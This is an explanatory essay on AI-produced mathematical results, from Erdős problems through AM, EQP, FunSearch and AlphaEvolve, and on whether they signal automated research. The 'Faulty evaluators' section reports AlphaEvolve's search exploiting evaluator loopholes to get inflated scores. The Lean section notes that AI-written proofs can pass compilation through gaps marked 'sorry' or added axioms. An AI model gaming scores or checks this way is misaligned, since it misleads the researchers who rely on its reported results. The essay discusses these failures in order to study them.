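# Minor mathematical discoveries by AI systems, and whether they are progress toward automated research

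## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Computer programs have produced new mathematical results since the 1970s, most of them small. In 2025, language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, began to produce such results often, and in 2026 they also produced some large ones. Mathematicians judge a new result by what it adds to mathematics. People who follow AI progress also treat such results as evidence about *automated research*, meaning AI systems that choose questions, work on them and judge the results without people directing the steps. *Automated AI research* is automated research on AI itself, in which AI systems improve their successors.

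In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated a chance of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. His case depended partly on whether AI can have new ideas, and he looked to mathematics for evidence. A team had directed one of Google's Gemini models at about 700 *Erdős problems*, which are among the thousands of questions posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists more than 1,000 of them on a website, and they range from easy and neglected to famous and very hard. By Clark's count, the team came back with 13 solutions, one of which it thought interesting. Clark gave two readings of this result and did not choose between them. The solutions might be an early sign of the creative intuition with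 which people move a field forward, or mathematics and computer science might be "oddly amenable to AI-driven invention", in which case success there would reveal little about other fields.

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 Erdős conjecture about distances between points in the plane. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. The announcement changed the evidence but did not answer Clark's question, because the new result also came from mathematics.

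Most of the results AI systems had produced before then were more modest. A *minor result* is new and correct but of narrow interest, and can usually be reached with known methods. A *major result* is one that experts in the area regard as an important advance, because of the question it answers or the method it introduces. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests AI systems on problems that were still open in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure. Mathematicians had forgotten them until Bloom's website revived interest, and straightforward changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them.

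### Conjectures, proofs, counterexamples and bounds

A *conjecture* is a statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has proved. Suppose a student works out n² + n + 41 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and gets 41, 43, 47 and 53. All four are prime, so she conjectures that the formula gives a prime for every whole number n. The formula also gives primes for the next 36 values of n.

A *counterexample* is a case in which a conjecture fails, and one is enough to refute it. At n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so it is not prime. Finding this counterexample took 41 trials, but checking it takes one multiplication. Adamczewski and Bloom use the term *generator–verifier gap* for problems like this, where the solution is an object that is hard to find but easy for a computer to test. Most open problems have no such gap, because they ask for a proof of a general statement.

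A *proof* is a chain of logical steps from accepted facts to the statement, and it covers every case. For example, we can prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. Any two odd numbers have the form 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers, and their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number. Checking a million pairs of odd numbers would not prove this, as the student's forty primes show.

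When mathematicians cannot determine a quantity exactly, they look for a lower and an upper bound on it, and an *improved bound* narrows the gap. One example is the number of colours needed to paint the whole plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The corners of a unit equilateral triangle all need different colours, so the number is at least three. Better arrangements of points raised this lower bound to four, and in 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised it to five. A pattern of hexagons shows that seven colours are enough, so the exact number is still unknown but must be five, six or seven.

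An improved bound can also refute a conjecture. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. For infinitely many n, OpenAI's model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. This improves on the best previous lower bound and disproves the conjecture.

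### Language model agents

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a language model as a function that assigns to any finite sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, appends it and repeats. By itself, a model only produces text. An *agent* is a model together with a *harness*, which *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) defines as code that calls a model. When the model writes a request in a set format, say for a literature search or a calculation, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. For example, the agent that Adamczewski and Bloom built for their test could run programs, edit files, delegate to copies of itself and consult an offline store of 476,000 mathematics papers. It worked on a problem until it had an accepted answer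 or had used up $300 or 72 hours.

The word also covers much larger arrangements. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had worked simultaneously on one problem in fluid dynamics. People write the harness, and often the first instructions, so some human judgement goes into any agent's work. An *autonomous result* is therefore one whose mathematical steps all came from the AI system, though people may have chosen the problem and checked the answer.

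### What Lean does and does not guarantee

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, and a proof that passes is called a *formal proof*. The statement then follows from the definitions and axioms in the files, so the reader need not trust whoever wrote the proof. But a file will still compile if its author marks a gap with the word "sorry" or declares a convenient extra axiom. A one-line command reveals both by listing the axioms a theorem depends on.

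The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as proofs by someone who may be trying to cheat. For the riskiest cases, it recommends that a person write the statement in a trusted file and that a tool called Comparator confirm that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. The result still depends on Lean's logic being sound, the checking tools working, and the trusted statement being written correctly.

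That last assumption causes the most trouble in practice. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write a complicated formula, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it, when the formula does not express the Riemann hypothesis. A more innocent case is Erdős problem 124, for which Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof in November 2025. When Nguyễn (2025) asked in the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard answered that someone who knew the Erdős problems first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports the mathematician Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem followed from a known theorem. Aristotle had therefore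 settled a weaker version than the one of interest, which checking the proof's steps could not have revealed.

Someone who knows the subject has to read the statement, as Bloom did for the 18 conjectures in his and Adamczewski's test that software had translated into Lean. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the kernel's acceptance of a proof doesn't show whether the theorem is new or whether it matters.

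### The stages of research

Proving statements is only part of a research mathematician's work. The table divides that work into six stages and marks the ones an AI system carries out when it solves an open problem from an existing list.

| Stage | What it involves | Does solving a listed problem exercise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Picking or inventing a question that is worth the effort | No; someone else posed it |
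| Finding an approach | Guessing which ideas or known theorems might settle it | Yes, though only lightly where a standard method works |
| Carrying it out | Writing the argument or construction in full | Yes |
| Checking | Making sure that each step holds and that the argument answers the question asked | In part; software can check the steps, and people usually confirm the meaning |
| Explaining | Showing others why the argument works and how it relates to earlier work | Not necessarily |
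| Deciding what comes next | Judging what the answer opens up and which question to take up now | No |

Mathematicians divide research into parts differently, but they agree that answering a given question is only one part. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set AI systems ten questions from their own unpublished work, each with a proof of about five pages or less. They say this tested only the finding and proving of answers, not the choice of questions or the building of new theories, which they consider more important in modern research. Their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous question about three-dimensional shapes. Perelman could not have found it without William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton's equation for how they change. An AI system given the finished question, with Thurston's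 and Hamilton's work in its training data, would start with most of the research already done.

The stages after the proof are less visible and can also fail. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes problem solving by itself as a chain in which someone generates a proof, verifies it and communicates it, other mathematicians digest it, and an improved version eventually enters the textbooks. Tao reports that the Erdős website already held dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that for many of them no expert had volunteered to check and vouch for the argument. Some of the people who submitted them said they were not qualified to do so themselves. Formal proof solves the problem of checking but can make explanation harder. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes problem 728 as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its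 own. The system's final output was a Lean file, which Sothanaphan had to translate into ordinary mathematics for other readers.

How much the explaining stage should count depends on whom the research is for. Tao thinks that acceptance by the community is inherently slow and human, and that authors and their tools cannot bring it about alone. Acceptance is a reasonable standard for mathematics, where understanding is much of the purpose. It applies less well to engineering, because a company that finds a faster way to train a model can use it before anyone understands why it works.

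### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of AI mathematics often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that AI can prove new statements, that it can do mathematical research, and that it can do AI research.

The weakest claim, that AI can prove new statements, is no longer in serious doubt. One new and correct proof is enough to establish it, and Adamczewski and Bloom name three Erdős problems, numbers 90 (the unit distance problem), 146 and 183, that were famous in their fields before AI systems solved them. Stronger claims are still debatable. Tao writes the claim as a template: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, can do some research-level tasks in some fields with some success rate. The strength of the claim depends on what replaces each "some". Companies announce successes more readily than failures, and they often leave out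 the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help.

Showing that AI can do mathematical research would require evidence on everything in the table above, including the choice of questions. A longer list of solved problems does not provide that evidence, however impressive the problems. Jiang and colleagues add that even a manuscript on an open problem does not by itself establish who was first, how significant the result is, or what the system could do elsewhere in the field.

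Much of AI research, unlike mathematics, consists of writing code, cleaning data, running experiments and fixing what breaks when a system grows. Clark suspects that AI could automate its own development by doing this work, without any radically new idea. If he is right, AI systems might do useful AI research while remaining poor at choosing mathematical questions. A system might also be very good at proving theorems but poor at AI research, because proving theorems doesn't require skill at designing experiments.

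In its May announcement, OpenAI moves within a few paragraphs from the proof to a "longer-term path toward more automated research", and then to a prediction that AI will play a serious role in the creative parts of "AI research itself". Yet it also says that people choose the problems that matter and decide which questions to pursue next, which leaves two stages of research to people. Outside mathematicians distinguished more carefully between the proof and what it might indicate. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), called the proof the first autonomous AI result that excited him in itself, rather than as a leading indicator. Minor results have little interest of their own, so they matter to the debate about automated research almost entirely as indicators.

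Mathematical discoveries can indicate progress toward automated research only if there is some reason to connect the two. *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, argues that AI agents do best where outputs are easy to verify, as they are in mathematics and as many are in AI research. This is plausible for the parts of AI research that resemble a test with a score, but it gives less support for the choice of questions, which can't be checked quickly. Clark treats ease of verification as a reason for caution. He cites AI's progress at tuning the low-level code that runs on AI chips, but adds that this work is unusually well suited to AI because its results are so easy to verify.

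## AM and the Robbins problem: programs before language models

AM and EQP, two of the best-known mathematical programs from before language models, did opposite kinds of work. In 1976, AM invented concepts and made conjectures but proved nothing. In 1996, EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for about 60 years, but people had to supply the statement. Neither program led to automated research, which is a reason to ask whether the newer results will.

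### AM: a program that chose its own questions

In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM*, Lenat (1976) tried to reproduce how mathematicians arrive at new concepts and plausible conjectures. He gave the program, AM, 115 starting concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, but no knowledge of numbers or proof. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots, most of them initially empty, for information such as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth. AM only picked slots and tried to fill them, but this often led it to define new concepts with slots of their own.

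About 250 rules of thumb, which Lenat called heuristics, guided these choices. One rule said that if ten times as many objects fail a test as pass it, a looser version of the test may be more interesting. Other rules rated each concept's worth numerically. The rules placed tasks on a list called the agenda, which recorded each task's priority and the reasons for doing it. AM repeatedly carried out the task with the highest priority and added any new tasks that came out of it. A task's priority could rise if a rule proposed it again for a different reason. Lenat explains that the program's only aim was to keep the "interestingness" of its activities as high as possible. It had no particular theorem to prove and no way to win or lose.

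AM's route to prime numbers began with equality. The program searched for examples of equal sets, found few, and loosened the test so that any two sets of the same size passed. This gave it a rudimentary concept of whole numbers. It derived addition from joining collections, then arrived at multiplication in four different ways, including repeated addition. When it found that the four agreed, it raised multiplication's worth rating.

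One of AM's rules was to study the inverse of any interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication breaks a number into the collections of numbers that multiply to give it, which led AM to factors and divisors. Another rule was to look at extreme cases whenever an operation's results can be put in order. Primes, such as 7, are at one extreme because their only divisors are 1 and themselves. At the other extreme are numbers such as 12, which has six divisors, more than any smaller number.

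Once it had the concept of primes, AM conjectured that every number can be written as a product of primes in only one way, which mathematicians had proved long before. It also conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is a sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and nobody had proved.

*Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) reports that AM rediscovered hundreds of known concepts and theorems in an hour. It found no new mathematics by itself, though Lenat credits it with inspiring a little, mainly about numbers with unusually many divisors. It also defined some useless concepts, including an operation that tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, "true" or "false", into a set. Lenat suggests finding rules for such programs by starting from a known discovery, with prime numbers as his first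 example, and working backwards to a rule that could have produced it. A program with rules found this way is likely to retrace known mathematics.

### Why AM stopped finding things

AM's output got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. Lenat's first explanation was that the program could not write good new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the areas it had reached. Heuristics come mostly from hindsight, because someone has to work in an area for a while before learning what works there. Lenat then built a successor, Eurisko. The paper *EURISKO* describes it as a program that learns new heuristics as well as new concepts.

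*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) gave a further explanation based on Lisp, the language in which Lenat wrote AM. The program stored concepts as short pieces of Lisp code and created new ones by making small changes to that code. Lisp works mainly with lists, and many basic mathematical ideas take only a few lines of it, so a small change often produced another meaningful idea.

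The step from equality to size is a good example. To test whether two lists are equal, a Lisp program can compare their first items, then do the same with the rest of each list until one runs out. If we delete the comparison of items, the program checks only whether both lists run out together. This one deletion turns a test for equality into a test for equal length, which is the idea behind counting. Few other subjects match a programming language this closely. When Lenat took Eurisko into new fields, he had to design the code for each concept so that small changes would again give sensible results.

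Outsiders also found it hard to tell which parts of the program had produced its results. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, complained that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. Their introduction, which Partridge (1990) reprinted under the same title, describes a habit among AI researchers of building a complex program, writing up a theory of how it works, and leaving out where the two differ. The program's output then seems to support a theory that the program does not follow.

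Lenat accepted much of this criticism. He said that the code contained about 150 rules, some very large, because he had merged rules that the thesis presents separately. He also admitted that he had not described some rules in enough detail, but he maintained that the agenda worked as he had reported. The criticism does not invalidate AM's results, but it makes them weaker evidence for Lenat's larger claim that a few hundred general rules can guide the invention of worthwhile concepts, because some of the credit may belong to details of the code that no reader of the thesis could see.

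### EQP: a program that proved a given statement

The Robbins problem comes from Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States wrote EQP, and McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, sets out the history. In 1933 Edward Huntington published three equations from which every law of Boolean algebra follows:

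- x + y = y + x
- (x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
- n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Shortly afterwards Herbert Robbins conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could replace the third:

- n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Robbins's equation is easy to check in Boolean algebra. The expression n(x + y) means "neither x nor y", and n(x + n(y)) means "y but not x". Joining them with "or" gives "not x", and the outermost n turns this back into x. The hard question was whether every system that obeys the first two equations and Robbins's equation must also obey Huntington's. Neither Robbins nor Huntington could find a proof, and the logician Alfred Tarski later studied the problem with his students.

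EQP built on important earlier work by people. In 1979 a student, S. Winker, took up the problem, and Larry Wos, a mathematician at Argonne, suggested that he look for extra conditions that would force a Robbins algebra to be Boolean. Winker found several. One requires only that the algebra contain two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). Winker proved by hand that this is enough, using ideas from computer searches, and a program proved it automatically in 1996. McCune therefore didn't need EQP to derive Huntington's equation, only to show that every Robbins algebra contains such a pair.

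EQP looked for a contradiction. McCune gave it Robbins's equation and the assumption that no such pair exists, and the program derived consequences until two of them clashed. It derived each new equation by substituting equals for equals. For example, Robbins's equation holds for every y, so we can choose y = n(a + b) + n(a + n(b)). By Robbins's equation itself, n(y) is then equal to a. If we put both facts into the original equation, we get a new one:

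- n(n(x + n(a + b) + n(a + n(b))) + n(x + a)) = x

The program can then combine the new equation with the old one, and the number of possible combinations soon grows enormous. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004), a lecture on the proof, explains how McCune kept the search manageable. EQP replaced long expressions with shorter equal ones whenever it could and skipped substitutions it could have made earlier. It also treated x + y and y + x as the same expression. This saved it from deriving every rearrangement separately, but two long sums could then match in a great many ways. In Hurd's example, matching x + x + x with y + z + u + v has 1,044,569 solutions. A further restriction cut these to 139, though in theory it could have made EQP miss a proof.

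The search succeeded on 10 October 1996, after about eight days on one workstation processor and with about 30 megabytes of memory. McCune had put a lot of work into making this possible. *33 Basic Test Problems* (McCune, 1997), written while the Robbins problem was still open, compares search strategies on 33 known theorems. *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997) quotes McCune's statement that the solution was not a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button". He ran the program many times, changing the settings after looking at the output.

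McCune also had the proof checked independently. EQP could not write out its proof in enough detail for another program to verify, so he used it to guide an older program, Otter, which could produce a detailed proof. A simple checking program then confirmed Otter's version, much as Lean's kernel checks proofs today.

EQP's proof is hard to classify as an autonomous result. By October 1996 programs had proved every step, but a person had found the intermediate goal that made the search feasible, and finding it was a mathematical contribution. A later search reduced this dependence by producing a machine proof that goes directly to Huntington's equation. The proof is on the web page for McCune's *Solution of the Robbins Problem*.

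The result also falls between minor and major. The question was well known, and strong mathematicians had failed to answer it. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation* notes that all proofs known in 2000 were still based on EQP's proof. But the answer had few consequences. In *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times*, Argonne National Laboratory lists a few theoretical applications, which concern the size of sets of axioms, and no practical ones. Argonne also rejects the newspaper's claim that computers had previously proved only easy conjectures.

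### Do these false starts tell us anything about later systems?

AM chose what to investigate but could not determine whether its conjectures were true, while EQP could establish a truth beyond reasonable doubt but could not judge which statements were worth proving. Combining the two would not have produced a mathematician, because EQP worked only with equations and AM's best conjectures were about whole numbers and primes.

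Both programs raised hopes of much more. In December 1996, an online post about EQP was titled *breakthrough in AI*, although its author conceded that the Robbins problem was on the fringe between mathematics and logic. No wave of automated mathematicians followed. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers later gave a lecture titled *What are the prospects for automatic theorem proving?* He counted the Robbins proof as a notable success but called progress in general disappointing, since many problems that a fairly good undergraduate could solve were far beyond the best programs. A sceptic could argue from this history that discoveries by language models need not lead to automated research either.

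One impressive result is weak evidence that a program has general mathematical ability. A person who worked out prime numbers from set theory, or solved a problem that had defeated Tarski, could probably do a great deal of other mathematics, but AM and EQP reached these results by narrow methods and could do little else. We therefore need to know what people contributed to a machine discovery, and whether the same method works on other problems, before we treat it as a sign of progress toward automated research.

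The history is much weaker evidence that later systems will stall, because the known reasons for these failures were specific to the programs. AM ran out of useful rules, and someone would have had to write more for each new area. EQP needed a problem made entirely of equations, and its searches grew too fast for most questions. These limitations don't apply in the same form to a general-purpose language model, which takes questions in ordinary language from any field and can write its own programs to do calculations. Its developers can also improve it across many fields at once, without writing new rules for each.

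Liu instead groups EQP with other "brute-force" programs that proposed no new ideas and only did faster what people could in principle have done given enough time. He regards later systems such as AlphaEvolve, in which a model proposes candidates and a program scores them, as an intermediate stage, because they still search a narrow space that someone fixed in advance. What a person could do in principle is a poor test for separating these cases, because a person with unlimited time could also carry out a language model's arithmetic. The range of problems a system can handle is a better test, and we can measure it.

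A project at Carnegie Mellon University combined the kinds of work that AM and EQP had done separately. In *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs*, Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues (2026) studied networks of points and links that contain neither s points all linked to each other nor t points with no links among them. They looked for networks in which adding or removing any single link would break one of these conditions. In 1982 Grinstead and Roberts knew of only four such networks and asked whether there were others.

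The team first used a conventional search program, which found a 19-point example for s = 4 and t = 5 once they restricted it to highly symmetrical networks. ChatGPT then wrote code that found examples for every t from 6 to 12. It used nine examples to work out a general pattern with 6t − 11 points, but the version available at the time, ChatGPT-5.1 Pro, could not prove that the pattern always worked. ChatGPT-5.4 Pro later proved it for every t from 4 upwards, which gives infinitely many such networks. Google's Gemini expanded the proof, and Aristotle turned it into more than 1,000 lines of Lean.

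The newer version of ChatGPT did better than the older one without needing special rules for this problem, a kind of progress that AM never made. But people posed the question, and the researchers steered ChatGPT toward the approaches they thought were promising. AM was weak at judging which ideas would succeed, and in this project people still did part of that judging.

### Gowers's short golden age

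Przybocki and colleagues connect their project with a prediction Gowers made in 2000. He expected computers to become good enough at proving theorems during the next century to revolutionise research in pure mathematics. Before that, he imagined a "golden age" in which computers would do the boring parts of the work and leave the deeper ideas to people. The Carnegie Mellon team believe this golden age is now beginning.

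In the prediction quoted in The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Gowers also thought this division of labour was unlikely to last long. It can last only while computers remain poor at the work left to people. Despite the slow progress after EQP, Gowers wrote in the abstract of a 2017 talk, *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, that computers would probably surpass people at finding proofs "within a small number of decades".

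By 2026 Gowers had some direct experience of this. The Decoder reports that GPT 5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had already spent considerable time on. He was glad to have the solutions but found the experience "not particularly pleasant", and he worried that the mathematical literature could grow enormously with no community of people left who understood it.

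## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: search guided by a score

Like AM, Google DeepMind's FunSearch finds mathematics by changing short programs. AM rated its own inventions with rules of thumb, but FunSearch runs each program and measures how well the output answers a question set by people. In this kind of *scored search*, a language model proposes candidates and a separate program scores each one, so the system can keep and vary the best. FunSearch appeared in December 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025.

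### The cap set problem

FunSearch's best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which Tao once called "perhaps my favourite open question". In two dimensions, the problem uses a grid of nine points, each with two coordinates that can be 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if their values in each coordinate are all the same or all different. Some lines, such as (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0), wrap around the edge of the grid. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one.

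The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. They use only the values 0 and 1, so no three of them can all differ in any coordinate, and three distinct points can't agree in both coordinates.

Five points are too many. Each of the three rows can hold at most two of them, so the rows must hold two, two and one. One point, P, is therefore alone in its row. Three other lines pass through P, and together they cover everything outside its row. The remaining four points lie on these three lines, so two of them must share a line, and those two and P fill it.

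In eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points, and mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to dimension six. Allowing only 0s and 1s again gives a cap set of 2⁸ = 256 points. Joining each of the 112 points in the largest six-dimensional cap set to each of the four points above gives 448. A more complicated combination of smaller sets had brought the record to 496. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, reported a cap set of 512 points that FunSearch had found without using any smaller ones.

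### How the loop works

The researchers wrote an evaluator, which counts the points in a proposed set and rejects the set if it contains a line. They also wrote a simple program that builds a set by repeatedly adding the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch only had to find the function that assigns these priorities. The priorities make no difference in the nine-point grid, where every order ends with four points, but in eight dimensions the size of the final set depends on them.

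The search begins with a function that gives every point the same priority. At each step, the system puts two of its existing functions into a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first, and adds the heading of a third. The language model writes the code for the third function. The evaluator runs the new function and discards it if it takes too long or produces an invalid set. Otherwise the function goes into a database with its score. High-scoring and short functions are more likely to appear in later prompts, so small improvements accumulate.

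A search like this can get stuck on one kind of function, so FunSearch keeps several separate populations. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of them and restarts each of those with the best function from a surviving population.

The language model was Codey, a Google model for writing code, with no extra training on the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues sampled it on the order of a million times. Only four of their 140 runs in dimension eight reached 512 points. They believe the model used little of the problem's context and mostly supplied varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas".

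FunSearch returns a program rather than a list of points, so people can read it and learn from it. This was most useful in a related search, which concerned how fast cap sets grow with dimension. The size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ, and mathematicians want to know C. A cap set with s points in n dimensions shows that C is at least the nth root of s. The new 512-point set in dimension eight did not improve the bound on C, because it gives only about 2.181, while the old 112-point set gives about 2.195.

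The best lower bounds on C come from *admissible sets*, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set that raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the set unchanged. They then limited FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry. The search space became much smaller, so they could go up to 24 coordinates, which raised the bound to 2.2202. The best upper bound, 2.756, was still much higher.

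### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve uses the same loop with fewer restrictions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that FunSearch changed one function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite a whole file of several hundred lines. Its evaluators can run for hours. It needs thousands of samples from the language model instead of millions and, unlike FunSearch, gets better results from better models. Google DeepMind also used it to speed up training of its own models.

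AlphaEvolve's most famous result is about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If the rows of one matrix are (a, b) and (c, d), and the rows of another are (e, f) and (g, h), the top right entry of their product is af + bh. The other three entries are also sums of two products, so the obvious method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. He obtained the top right entry by adding a(f − h) and (a + b)h. This still takes two multiplications, but he used both products again in other entries, and reusing products in this way saves one multiplication overall.

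Saving one multiplication matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. We can treat a 4-by-4 matrix as a 2-by-2 matrix of 2-by-2 blocks and use Strassen's method at both levels, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, using the method at all ten levels reduces the number of multiplications from about 1,074 million to 282 million. Strassen's method needs more additions, but they matter less as the matrices grow.

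AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Google DeepMind presented this as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years.

Methods with 48 multiplications or fewer already existed, but they had a limitation. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published one based on this identity:

- x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

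In the 4-by-4 case, each of the 16 entries needs two products like the first one on the right, which makes 32. The products we subtract each depend on a single row or a single column, so the whole table needs only 16 of them, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970. However, the identity assumes that xy = yx, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so we can't use these methods on blocks, and the saving doesn't compound as Strassen's does. In 2022, DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47 multiplications and does work on blocks, but only in arithmetic modulo 2.

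AlphaEvolve's method was new because it works on blocks of complex numbers, but the complex numbers turned out to be unnecessary. In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed it into an equivalent method that uses 48 multiplications and works wherever division by 2 is possible. The result has modest practical importance, since people had already proved much better bounds for very large matrices.

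### Sixty-seven problems

Google DeepMind's first AlphaEvolve paper covered mathematics only briefly. Georgiev and colleagues, a team that included Tao, then tried the system on 67 problems, some of which mathematicians had already solved. They usually ran it in *search mode*, where the model writes a program that searches for a good object instead of one that produces it directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little computation.

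The system rediscovered the best known construction for most of the problems and improved on it for several. The table gives some of the improvements and one clear failure.

| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | The upper bound is 868 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (lower is better) | 2.9121 | 2.8945 | Further small gains are likely |
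| Upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | |
| Upper bound for difference bases (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | AlphaEvolve needed code for a known construction |
| Lower bound in a problem on sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | Others later reached 1.173077 with more traditional mathematics |
| Longest sequence in the Erdős discrepancy problem, for discrepancy 2 (higher is better) | 1,160 | 380 | AlphaEvolve reached only 200 without a hint |

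These results are all constructions. An arrangement of 593 spheres proves that 593 is possible, but a search for arrangements can't rule out 594. AlphaEvolve also looked for counterexamples to several famous conjectures, including Sidorenko's conjecture about networks, and found none, which is only weak evidence that the conjectures are true.

### Faulty evaluators

A scored search raises whatever number the evaluator returns, even if the number doesn't measure what people wanted. Georgiev and colleagues ran into this with the first problem they tried. They wanted a function whose integrals had a certain property, and their evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions, which received impossibly high scores because the estimates of their integrals were badly wrong.

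For example, an evaluator might test whether a function is positive everywhere by checking it only at whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) would pass because it equals 1 at every whole number, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. A search that tries thousands of functions may well find one like this and keep it because it scores highly. The team found similar loopholes where an evaluator relied on answers from a cheap language model.

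Better evaluators can prevent much of this, though they are usually slower. In hindsight, the team would have restricted that first search to step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed set of intervals and much easier to integrate reliably. For another problem, they wrote a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For the spheres in 11 dimensions, they let the search nearly eliminate the overlaps, then proved that an exact arrangement exists nearby.

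Even an accurate score can mislead. One problem is to find how few distinct pairwise sums and products a set of N numbers can have at the same time, in arithmetic modulo a prime p. When N is about √p, the best known constructions have about N^1.5 of each. With primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better, but the team worked out that the advantage came from features that become negligible as the numbers grow. The evaluator had counted correctly, but it could not test the very large primes that the problem is about.

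### How much did people contribute?

In all of this work, people chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and decided what kind of object to look for. Liu objects that such systems search a narrow space fixed in advance, but grants that the model contributes a form of intuition by selecting which example to try next. This makes some searches feasible that brute force could not finish.

The 67-problem study also shows how much AlphaEvolve depended on advice. A difference basis is a set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} gives every number from 1 to 6. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record for difference bases until the team showed it code for a construction by the mathematician James Singer. In general, it did much better for users who were experts in the problem.

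Sometimes a small hint was enough to improve AlphaEvolve's results. A *Nikodym set* is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In one two-dimensional case, AlphaEvolve failed to find sets as small as the best known ones. When the team ran it again and told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it found several constructions of that size.

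Georgiev and colleagues reply that AlphaEvolve can work on large classes of problems "without requiring extensive expert supervision for each new problem". Setting up a problem took them at most a few hours on average, and they expect a traditional approach would usually take significantly longer. For one of the easier problems, beating the published record cost a few dollars in calls to a language model.

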